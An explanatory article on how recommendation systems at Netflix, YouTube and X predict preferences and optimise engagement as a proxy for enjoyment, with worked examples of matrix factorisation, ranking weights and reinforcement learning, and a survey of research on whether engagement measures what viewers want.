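# Recommendation systems that optimise for enjoyment, and their effect on what people watch and like

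## What do recommendation systems do, and what are they built to maximise?

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders items, such as films, songs, products, news stories or videos, by predicting how a user will respond to them. The computer scientist Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It asked people a few questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. Later systems rarely use such questions and work mostly from records of what people have watched, clicked and skipped.

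These systems now choose most of what people see on the largest video services. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided an antitrust case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that people spend more than 70% of their TikTok time in the For You feed, a stream of short videos that an algorithm picks for each user. Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of what replaced friends' content is recommended video from strangers.

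Netflix (2026) reports that members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of that viewing to recommendations, but the percentage is over a decade old. It comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), in which two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, wrote that the system "influences choice" for about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. That 80% can include viewing that recommendations did not cause, such as when a member already meant to watch a series and happened to find it on the homepage.

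### What a viewer sees

Netflix offers viewers in the United States about 7,000 titles, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), but a television can show only a few at a time. One title, the "billboard", stretches across the full width of the screen, above rows with labels such as Continue Watching, Top Picks for You or Korean TV Shows. In 2015 a homepage had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each. Most use of the recommendations falls within the first five titles of the first five rows, and nearly all of it within the first ten titles of the first ten rows.

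Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, after looking at 10 to 20 titles and considering perhaps three in detail. The order of the page therefore matters a great deal, and the software sets all of it, including which rows appear, which row is on top, and which title comes first in each. Two people who both see a row called Suspenseful Movies often find completely different films in it.

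The software also chooses the picture shown for each title. Netflix's *The Power of a Picture* reports consumer research in which members spent an average of 1.8 seconds on each title, with most of their attention on the artwork. Netflix began testing several images for a title to find the one that drew the most viewing, and later matched images to individual viewers. Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users’ viewing habits* gives the example of *Good Will Hunting*. Someone who mostly watches romances sees the main character with his love interest, while someone who mostly watches comedies is more likely to see Robin Williams.

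Until recently, Netflix assembled this page from the output of several specialised models. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that generates the whole page row by row, based on the viewer's history, the time of day and the device. It can generate a few rows, then use the viewer's response to them when generating the next few.

A short-video app starts playing a video instead of showing a page of options, so the viewer's main choice is whether to keep watching or swipe to the next one. The system can learn from each swipe.

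### Enjoyment, engagement and the proxy between them

*Learning a Personalized Homepage* (Alvino and Basilico, 2015) describes the purpose of Netflix's homepage as helping each member easily find something to watch "that they will enjoy". Enjoyment here means how much a person likes the experience. Platforms cannot record it directly, but they can record engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and similar behaviour. They therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it really wants.

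At Netflix, the proxy is a score. Wang and colleagues explain that an internal reward system assigns one to every title a member saw on the page. A series that a member binge-watches in one night scores higher than a film they play for ten minutes, and a title they abandon gets a negative score. Netflix trains the model on these scores. According to Aridor and colleagues, the signals behind them, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, are proxies for long-term retention, meaning whether members keep paying. Enjoyment is only inferred, since people who like what they watch presumably watch more and stay.

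Engineers sort evidence about users into two kinds. Explicit feedback is what users say about an item, through a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is what their behaviour suggests, as when someone stops watching a film after 15 minutes. Economists draw a similar distinction between stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do.

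What people say they want to watch can differ from what they actually watch. In a 2013 Wired interview, which Downes.ca reproduces in part, Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix said that many people report often watching foreign films or documentaries, but "in practice, that doesn't happen very much." His colleague Xavier Amatriain called many of the ratings "aspirational". The judge in the Meta case reasoned similarly, writing in a passage that Pixel Envy quotes that whatever users might say they desire, they seem to be drawn to "unconnected videos picked just for them". Pixel Envy objects that outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's experiments measured the quality of people's experience or only its quantity. The objection also applies to the Netflix engineers' claims, because behaviour shows only what people chose from the options in front of them, and people sometimes regret their choices.

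Companies choose between versions of a system by running an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users. One group gets version A and another gets version B. Because users are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the software. When Netflix tested its new page-building model this way, the measure of engagement it uses for launch decisions rose by 0.24%, which Wang and colleagues call one of the largest algorithm-driven gains in recent years. Engineers thus use the proxy to train the model, and managers use it to decide whether to keep the model.

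### From star ratings to viewing time

Recommendation systems once estimated how much people would enjoy something by predicting how they would rate it. When Netflix rented DVDs by post, it asked customers to rate films from one to five stars, and its software, Cinematch, predicted how many stars a customer would give to films they had not rated. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a public contest, the Netflix Prize, to improve those predictions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the company released about 100 million ratings and offered $1 million to the team that could beat Cinematch by more than 10%.

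Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. In an example from Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an algorithm predicts three stars and the customer gives four, so the error is one. Squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight.

Netflix adopted two algorithms from the contest but never used the full system that won in 2009. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* (2012) quotes the company as saying that the further gains in accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The business had also changed by then. With DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film at all. Streaming let Netflix record what each member played, when, on which device and how intensively, as well as what they saw on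 the page but didn't play. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concluded that there were much better ways to help people find videos than looking only for a high predicted rating.

Behaviour had practical advantages over ratings, because every viewer produces it continuously and without effort, while only some people rate what they watch. Netflix still wanted explicit feedback, and in 2017 it replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity rose by 200% in tests of the change. The company also began showing a "% Match" score beside each title, which used viewing habits to predict what the member might enjoy.

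YouTube never relied as heavily on star ratings, but it also changed its target. Until 2012, its search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. A view begins with a click, so uploaders learned to attract clicks with thumbnails that had little to do with the video. YouTube's blog post announcing the change gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. It said the site would now favour videos that increased the time viewers spent watching, both on the next video and on the ones after it.

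The episode is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. View counts give some indication of which videos people want to see, as long as nobody gains much by inflating them. Once the site uses views to decide which videos to promote, uploaders have a reason to get views by any means available, and the counts become a less reliable guide. Watch time is harder to inflate, because a misleading picture does not keep anyone watching for long. But according to the same post, some creators had shortened their videos to raise the share of each one that people finished, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both.

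Time on the site rose immediately. The company read the result as good news for viewers, reasoning that people who watch more are happier with what they find. But the increase is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because a system that selects videos for watch time should raise watch time whether or not viewers feel better.

YouTube then set itself what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, around seven times the level of 2012. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation algorithm had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which the company gauges from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, among other signals. How far these signals displaced viewing time is disputed. At a trial in Los Angeles over whether social media companies had designed their products to hook children, the engineering executive Cristos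 Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", while the plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made engagement a priority. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) also quotes Goodrow as saying that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found against both defendants, Meta and YouTube's owner Google, in March 2026. Google said it planned to appeal.

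### Why companies want viewing time

Platforms funded by advertising make more money when people use them for longer. Facebook and Instagram are free in most of the world, and Meta auctions places in each person's feed to advertisers. The longer people scroll, the more places it can sell. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta's advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. The court also described an experiment in which Facebook withheld all advertisements from a small group of users, who then spent 7% more time on the platform. Advertisements therefore reduce the time people spend there, and Meta decides how many to show each user partly according to how much they put that person off.

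A subscription business earns nothing extra when a paying member watches another hour, so its interest is in preventing cancellations. In 2015, a low single-digit percentage of Netflix members cancelled each month, many of them simply because a payment failed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credited years of work on recommendations with reducing the monthly rate by several percentage points. The distinction between subscription and advertising businesses has since become less clear, as Netflix now also sells a cheaper plan with advertisements.

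In principle, subscription services have more reason than advertising-funded ones to care about enjoyment, because an hour that leaves a member indifferent does little to keep them subscribed. But cancellations are rare and come long after the recommendations that might have prevented them, so they are a poor signal for training software to rank titles. Subscription services therefore train on much the same data about plays and minutes watched as advertising-funded ones.

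### Three separate questions

Suppose Netflix moves a row of Korean dramas to the top of the homepage of someone who has never watched one, and they finish three in a month. Anyone who says the algorithm has changed that person's taste is making several separate claims at once.

To tell whether the system changed what the person watched, we have to compare them with similar people who did not get the row. They might have searched for the dramas by name anyway, perhaps because a friend had already recommended them.

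Someone can watch a lot of Korean dramas because a row on the screen offers them, and feel much the same about them afterwards. A preference shift is a change in what the person likes, rather than in what the screen offers, so it should last after the row is removed. The person would search for Korean dramas, or rate them more highly than before.

Whether recommendations harm viewers is a separate question from whether they change viewers' tastes. A new taste may give someone pleasure for years, and a month of viewing that changes no tastes may still leave them short of sleep. More hours on the service don't show whether viewers are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues could measure in fine detail how much recommendations add to viewing at Netflix, but they declined to make precise claims about the value to users, because different mechanisms could produce the same extra viewing and leave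 people better off to different degrees.

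## How does a system predict what a person will enjoy?

Recommendation systems use a person's past responses, and those of other people, to predict how that person will respond to something new. Suppose Maya and Tom have finished the same four crime series, and Tom has also finished a fifth. The fifth series is then a reasonable suggestion for Maya. Engineers call this collaborative filtering, because it uses the records of many users to filter the catalogue for each one. The software needs no information about the series, such as their genre.

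The simplest systems compare people's ratings. To predict Maya's rating of a film, the software finds the users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averages their ratings of that film, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This works badly when people have rated few of the same films, which is usually the case. The Netflix Prize data covered about 480,000 customers and 17,770 films, but almost 99% of the possible ratings were missing.

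### Tastes as short lists of numbers

Matrix factorisation, the best-known technique to come out of the Netflix Prize, predicts missing ratings by giving every user and film a short list of numbers, called a vector. For each prediction, the software multiplies each number in the user's vector by the number in the same position in the film's vector, then adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is large when the user and the film have large numbers in the same positions.

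Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Maya's vector is (2, 0.5).

| Film | Vector | Calculation | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick comedy | (2, 0.2) | 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Bittersweet family film | (1.2, 1.4) | 2 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 | 3.1 |
| War documentary | (0.3, 2.2) | 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 2.2 | 1.7 |

The system would recommend the comedy. Nobody labels the numbers for the software, though someone looking at the table might call the first "lightness" and the second "seriousness". The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the dot products come close to the ratings people have given.

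Suppose Maya watches the family film and gives it four stars. The prediction was 3.1, so the error is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.81. To reduce the squared error, the software multiplies the error by a small number, here 0.1, to get 0.09. It then adds 0.09 times the film's vector to Maya's, and 0.09 times Maya's original vector to the film's. Maya's vector becomes (2.11, 0.63), the film's becomes (1.38, 1.45), and the prediction rises to about 3.8. The software goes through all the known ratings many times in this way, until the total squared error stops falling. Engineers usually add a penalty for large numbers in the vectors, which keeps the software from giving a person an extreme vector to fit only three or four ratings.

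Maya's rating also changes the predictions for films she has never seen. Her new vector raises her prediction for the war documentary from 1.7 to 2.0, because the family film and the documentary both have a sizeable second number. The family film's vector has changed too, so the system's predictions of how much other people will enjoy that film also change slightly.

Vectors learned this way can capture a good deal about films. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a related model using only the viewing records of about two million Netflix members in the United States, then measured how similar the titles' vectors were on a scale from −1 to 1. The dating show *Love Is Blind* was close to *Married at First Sight* (0.48) and far from the action film *Faster* (−0.36). *Despicable Me 4* was close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* (0.73) and far from the adult drama *A Man in Full* (−0.53). Genre and cast,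 by contrast, have long been poor predictors of which films people will choose.

The method has no viewing data to learn from when nobody has watched a title, which engineers call the cold-start problem. One remedy is to start from a description of the title. For new releases, Zielnicki and colleagues used vectors built from a title's basic characteristics and from labels that people had assigned to it.

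### From ratings to choices

A service that records behaviour can predict whether a person will play a title at all. Zielnicki and colleagues give each title a score for each person on each day. The score is the dot product of the person's vector and the title's vector, plus a bonus if the title appears among that person's recommendations. The bonus depends on whether the title appears on the billboard, among the top 25 titles or among the top 100.

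The model then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total for all titles plus 1, where the 1 stands for watching nothing that day. In a catalogue of only two titles, a thriller might score 1 for Maya and a comedy 0. The thriller contributes 2.72 to the total, the comedy 1 and watching nothing 1, which makes 4.72. Maya therefore has a 58% chance of watching the thriller, a 21% chance of watching the comedy and a 21% chance of watching nothing. If Netflix puts the comedy on her billboard, and this adds 1 to its score, the two titles tie at 42% each and the chance that she watches nothing falls to 16%.

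Maya is now twice as likely to watch the comedy, although her vector hasn't changed. A system that ignored placement would treat the extra viewing as evidence that she likes comedies, show her more of them, and count the resulting viewing as further evidence. The bonus is meant to prevent this mistake, but it is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them even without a recommendation.

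### Finding candidates and ranking them

A large platform cannot run its best model on every item for every visit, so it works in stages. A method that needs little computation first retrieves hundreds of candidates from a catalogue of thousands or millions, and one that needs more then ranks them.

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes much of the code for its For You feed, so outsiders can follow its stages in unusual detail. According to the notes to its May release (X, 2026), the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for promising posts from everyone else. To search, it uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a vector and another to turn each post into a vector. It then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's vector. Matrix factorisation uses the same arithmetic, which is fast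 here because the software can compute the posts' vectors in advance. But a post the search misses cannot appear in the feed, even if the user would have liked it.

Next, filters remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words. A larger neural network then estimates the probability of 15 responses to each remaining post. Eleven count in a post's favour or at least show interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, following the author or pausing to read. The other four are negative: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

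The network scores each post without reference to the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse, but a post then scores the same whether it is its author's only post on the list or one of ten. A separate step therefore lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear more than once. The system also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the list, takes the top posts and checks once more for deleted, violent or spam posts. Other components add advertisements and suggestions of whom to follow.

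### One score from many predictions

To put posts in order, the system has to reduce 15 probabilities to a single number, the ranking score. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on for every response

Many platforms use a formula of this kind, and some include the predicted answer to a survey question as one of the terms. Engineers can check the predicted probabilities against what users go on to do, but they have no such check for the weights, which people at the company choose according to how much it wants a like compared with a reply or a share.

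A small change in a weight can reverse the order of two items. Suppose a system is ranking a cooking clip and a clip of two people arguing, with a weight of 1 on finishing a clip and −20 on tapping "not interested". The table shows the result for two possible weights on commenting.

| | Chance of finishing | Chance of commenting | Chance of "not interested" | Score if a comment weighs 10 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
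|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking clip | 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Argument clip | 40% | 5% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

With a weight of 10 on comments, the argument clip scores 0.70 (0.40 for finishing, plus 0.50 for comments, minus 0.20 for annoyance) and ranks above the cooking clip. With a weight of 5, it scores 0.45 and ranks below it, even though the system's predictions about the viewer are the same. Lowering the weight would also change every other user's feed, so the whole platform would show more cooking and less arguing. Anyone who studied only the accuracy of the predictions would miss this change.

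### What X's published weights show

Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023. According to NYU's CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a file in that release, taken at face value, made a reply worth 27 retweets or 54 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that platforms often change such weights, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

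X released the code for a new recommendation system in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An August release added the numbers X uses to weight different signals and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today lists the main weights, drawing on an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider.

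| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The system calculates a post's score before the user has done anything, multiplying each weight by the predicted probability of that action. Social Media Today describes the weights as points per action, which could wrongly suggest that a post loses 234 points whenever someone reports it. Reports are rare, so their probability is usually tiny, and a large weight lets them have a noticeable effect on the total. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% chance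 of a like.

A reply was worth ten likes in August 2026, compared with 54 in 2023, and the weights have continued to change since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of the AI model Claude, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72 in a release from after 24 November. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, because doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged. Relative to a like, the "not interested" penalty is now slightly milder, cancelling about 79 likes compared with about 86 in August, although Mick presents it as harsher than August's −43.2. Relative to a copied link, which still has a weight of 20, the penalty has grown by more than a quarter.

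X also changed what goes into the predictions. It wrote in its notes from May that "we have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer write rules about which posts are relevant and the neural network learns this from users' behaviour. But a network can learn only from the data it receives. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that data on which users follow each other "was missing from the algo", so replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). In July, X began giving more prominence to replies from people the user follows (Moon, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

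In October, Musk also announced that X was developing models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), which added that the effect on feeds was uncertain. Mick's reading of the later code suggests one reason for the uncertainty. The code predicts whether a user will finish a video of more than 30 seconds but gives that prediction a weight of zero, so it does not affect the score until someone at the company raises the weight.

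Mick also found labels for posts that seem designed to attract replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the label for replies, "predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". Under that rule, even a correct prediction that many people will reply would not raise the post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is not in the public code.

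Researchers dispute how far the releases let outsiders check the feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who called the January code a "redacted" version of the algorithm. The August release partly answered this criticism by including the weights. It did less to address Gregor Wiedemann's argument, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that the January code was less transparent than it looked because a trained model now controls the selection. Even when the formula is public, it is hard to tell from a network's millions of learned numbers why it gives one post a 5% chance of a reply and another 1%. X has published a small pre-trained version of its model that anyone can run, but outsiders cannot confirm that the live feed uses exactly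 the published code and weights. The releases are good evidence of how such a system works, but weaker evidence of why someone saw a particular post.

### Viewing histories as sequences

Basic matrix factorisation gives each user one vector, which combines everything they have watched, regardless of order. But someone who watched comedies all spring and war documentaries for the past week probably wants something different tonight from someone who did the reverse.

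Newer systems recalculate the user's vector from the sequence of videos the user has watched. Most use a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from the words before it, and a recommendation system can predict the next video in the same way. The key operation is attention, which weights each video in the history by how useful it is for predicting the next one.

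Zielnicki and colleagues use a simplified form of attention. Their model looks up the vectors of the titles a person has watched, in order. A small neural network transforms those vectors and assigns a weight to each. The model then takes the weighted average and passes it through another small network to get the person's current vector. During training, the model predicts the next choice at every point in the history, using only the choices before it.

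The three films from the earlier example show why order matters. This calculation leaves out the small networks and assumes the model has learned weights of 0.6 for the latest film, 0.3 for the one before and 0.1 for the oldest. A viewer who watched the slapstick comedy, then the family film, then the war documentary gets the vector (0.74, 1.76), which points towards serious films. Watching them in the opposite order gives (1.59, 0.76), which points towards light ones.

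This design also saves a lot of computing. The model stores a vector for each of about 7,000 titles but none for the two million people, because it can calculate theirs from their histories when needed. Zielnicki and colleagues built it to study demand, and Netflix doesn't use it to choose what appears on its homepage. Netflix's live system no longer uses the matrix factorisation it relied on a decade ago, and the researchers estimate that going back to it would reduce viewing by 4%.

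X's ranking model is a transformer too, adapted from the code of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. It takes the candidate posts and the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and produces the probabilities used in the ranking score.

A change in someone's vector means the system now predicts they will enjoy different things, but it doesn't necessarily mean their preferences have changed. They may have watched different things because they had a free week or a relative was visiting.

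### Systems that output the next item

The systems described so far score items from a list. A generative recommender instead produces a code for the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. The code identifies a video already in the catalogue.

The main difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. A language model chooses among perhaps a hundred thousand words and word fragments, while a video platform may have billions of videos and receive new ones every second. Engineers often deal with this by giving each video a short sequence of codes derived from its content, so that similar videos begin with the same codes. The first code might correspond to something like cooking, the next to baking and the next to bread, though the software learns the groups and they may not match human categories. The model generates one code at a time. A new baking video shares its first few codes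 with older ones, so the model can recommend it before many people have watched it, which eases the cold-start problem.

Several large companies have published designs. Meta's engineers described one in 2024 that treats a user's actions as a kind of language. Its models have up to 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In 2025 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou published OneRec, which replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model that generates a whole batch of video recommendations for a session. YouTube's PLUM, also from 2025, further trains a language model that has already learned from ordinary text, using the codes for videos and records of what people watched. Netflix's GenPage is a similar design that builds a homepage row by row.

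Generating items directly can remove the visible ranking formula, but the company still has to decide what the system should favour. A model trained only to continue viewing histories would imitate past behaviour, including the times people watched something dull because it was on the screen. Companies therefore train the models further to favour items that earn a high reward. Kuaishou uses a separate model to score possible batches of videos and tunes OneRec towards those that score well. The company sets how much a finished video or a like adds to the reward as part of training, where outsiders can see that choice less easily than they can in X's table of weights.

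### Trying things out

A recommendation system learns mostly from items it has already shown. If it wrongly predicts that Maya will dislike Korean dramas, it won't show her any, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Engineers therefore make the system explore, which means it sometimes shows items with lower predicted scores to learn how people respond.

This is necessary because a clip can't be judged reliably from a few viewings. Suppose the system has shown one clip to 1,000 people, of whom 100 liked it, and a new clip to ten people, none of whom did. Even if the new clip's true rate of likes were also 10%, the chance of getting no likes from ten people would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A system that dropped every clip that got no likes from its first ten viewers would therefore lose more than a third of the clips that were just as good as the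 popular one.

The simplest way to explore is to fill a small share of places at random. A more efficient way is to favour items whose predictions are uncertain, since they may turn out to be excellent and a few more showings will reveal whether they are. X appears to reserve a place for exploration. According to Mick, a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers can appear at around the 16th position in strangers' feeds during its first two hours or first 200 views, and early likes help determine which posts appear there.

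When a system explores, the person who sees an experimental item will on average enjoy it less than the system's best guess, and most of the benefit goes to later users. Exploration also gives researchers useful evidence, because chance partly decides who sees what, as in an A/B test. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random exploration in Netflix's system to separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste of the person who received it.

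### Counting more than the next response

A system that predicts likes and viewing time for each item separately doesn't account for what the viewer does afterwards. Suppose a viewer would watch a prank clip for three minutes and then close the app, but would watch a cooking clip for two minutes and then two more clips for two minutes each. The prank clip has the longer viewing time, but showing the cooking clip leads to six minutes of viewing over the whole visit instead of three.

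The difference lies in the horizon, which is how far ahead engineers train a system to count the consequences of a recommendation. In the example, a horizon of one clip favours the prank and a horizon of three clips favours the cooking. YouTube's 2012 change lengthened the horizon in a simple way, by rewarding time spent on later videos as well as the next one.

Reinforcement learning does this more systematically by treating recommendations as a series of actions, each of which brings a reward, such as minutes watched, and learning to choose actions that lead to a high total. Engineers usually count later rewards slightly less by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cooking clip is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2, or about 5.4 minutes. With a factor of zero, only the immediate two minutes count, as with a horizon of one.

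In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described an early large-scale version that they had tested on YouTube. Their system used a user's history to give each of several million videos a probability of being recommended. When a recommendation led to a high total reward, training raised its probability in similar situations. They added up rewards over four to ten hours, so the total covered roughly one day's visit and did not include whether the person came back the following week.

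The system could not learn by trying millions of random videos on real viewers, so it learned from records of what earlier versions of YouTube had recommended. Those versions had favoured some videos heavily, and a video that they recommended often would collect many rewards just by appearing often. The engineers corrected for this by reweighting the records. For example, if the old system had a 1% chance of recommending a video in some situation, the record counts double when the new system would have a 2% chance, and half when it would have a 0.5% chance.

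Learning from longer-term results is much harder, which is one reason subscription services train their systems on plays and minutes watched instead of cancellations. A person may see thousands of recommendations in a month, and there is very little evidence of how much any one of them contributed to the decision to stay subscribed. Training on longer-term results can make a system favour a satisfying evening over a quick click, but it can also reward the system for changing what a person will respond to later.

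## Do clicks and viewing time measure enjoyment?

People usually watch more of what they like, so clicks and viewing time are some evidence of enjoyment. But people also scroll out of habit, stay to argue with strangers, or keep using an app because all their friends have it. Records of clicks and viewing time don't show the difference, so a system trained on them will recommend more of whatever people spent time on, whether or not they enjoyed it.

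### A viewer of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misread its users even if the people running it want to make them happy. In their example, a guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

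Here is an invented numerical example of the mistake. Maya can choose between two feeds, and she loses a point for every ten minutes she spends on either one, because she could have done something else with the time.

| | Minutes watched | Enjoyment | Value of lost time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Feed B | 60 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

A system that optimises for viewing time picks Feed B because she watches it for three times as long, even though it leaves her worse off than watching nothing. It records that she watched one feed for 20 minutes and the other for 60, but not how much she enjoyed either.

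Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how someone ends up watching a feed like B. They divide the viewer into an impulsive part and a reflective part. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. The reflective part can stop only when an item lacks that appeal. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the visit is likely to go.

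Three features of the content determine the outcome. Its value (v) is how much the reflective part gets from each item while it is still interested. Its span (q) is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more. Its moreishness (p) is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to watch another. If W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere, the averages for a visit are:

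items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the viewer wants. The second covers items they watch after they have had enough, which take time and bring no benefit. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the viewer wants five items on average and gains one point from each. The next table uses these numbers to show what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

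| Moreishness | Items wanted | Extra items | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | The viewer does not open the app | – | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tracked only the length of visits would see them grow from five items to ten, and then see the viewer quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, visits are longest at the point where the viewer gains nothing from them. Maya would also stop opening Feed B if she could foresee the result, but someone who underestimates how long they will stay might keep opening it for years.

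The platform could also have reached ten items by improving its content. If the span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing is moreish, the viewer wants ten items, watches ten and gains ten points. In an A/B test that measured visit length, the two changes would look equally successful, even though improving the content doubled the viewer's gain and the other change reduced it to zero.

Engagement can still be a good guide under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising value to the viewer if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point and then diverge. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no role, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because the site did not offer the short one that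 would have answered their question.

The model contains no data about real viewers, so we can't use it to tell which of these cases is common. In the model, only the reflective part's judgement counts. Someone who thinks an hour of mindless fun is worth having for its own sake would score Feed B differently.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then read both sets,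 mixed in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

They preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Twitter's ranking therefore increased use while choosing political posts that its users would rather not have seen. It presumably did better on other posts, since users slightly preferred its choices overall.

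The researchers had predicted that the ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. People reported feeling happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09). Choosing posts for the reactions they get seems to favour those that provoke strong feelings, pleasant or not.

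Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was happier and less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want to see may therefore give them a calmer feed that challenges them less. A platform choosing from millions of posts might avoid this. The researchers had only about 20 per person, and Twitter had already selected about half of those for engagement.

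The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which probably encourages more reflection than scrolling does. Their answers are good evidence of what they wanted on reflection, but weaker evidence of how much they would have enjoyed the same tweets while scrolling.

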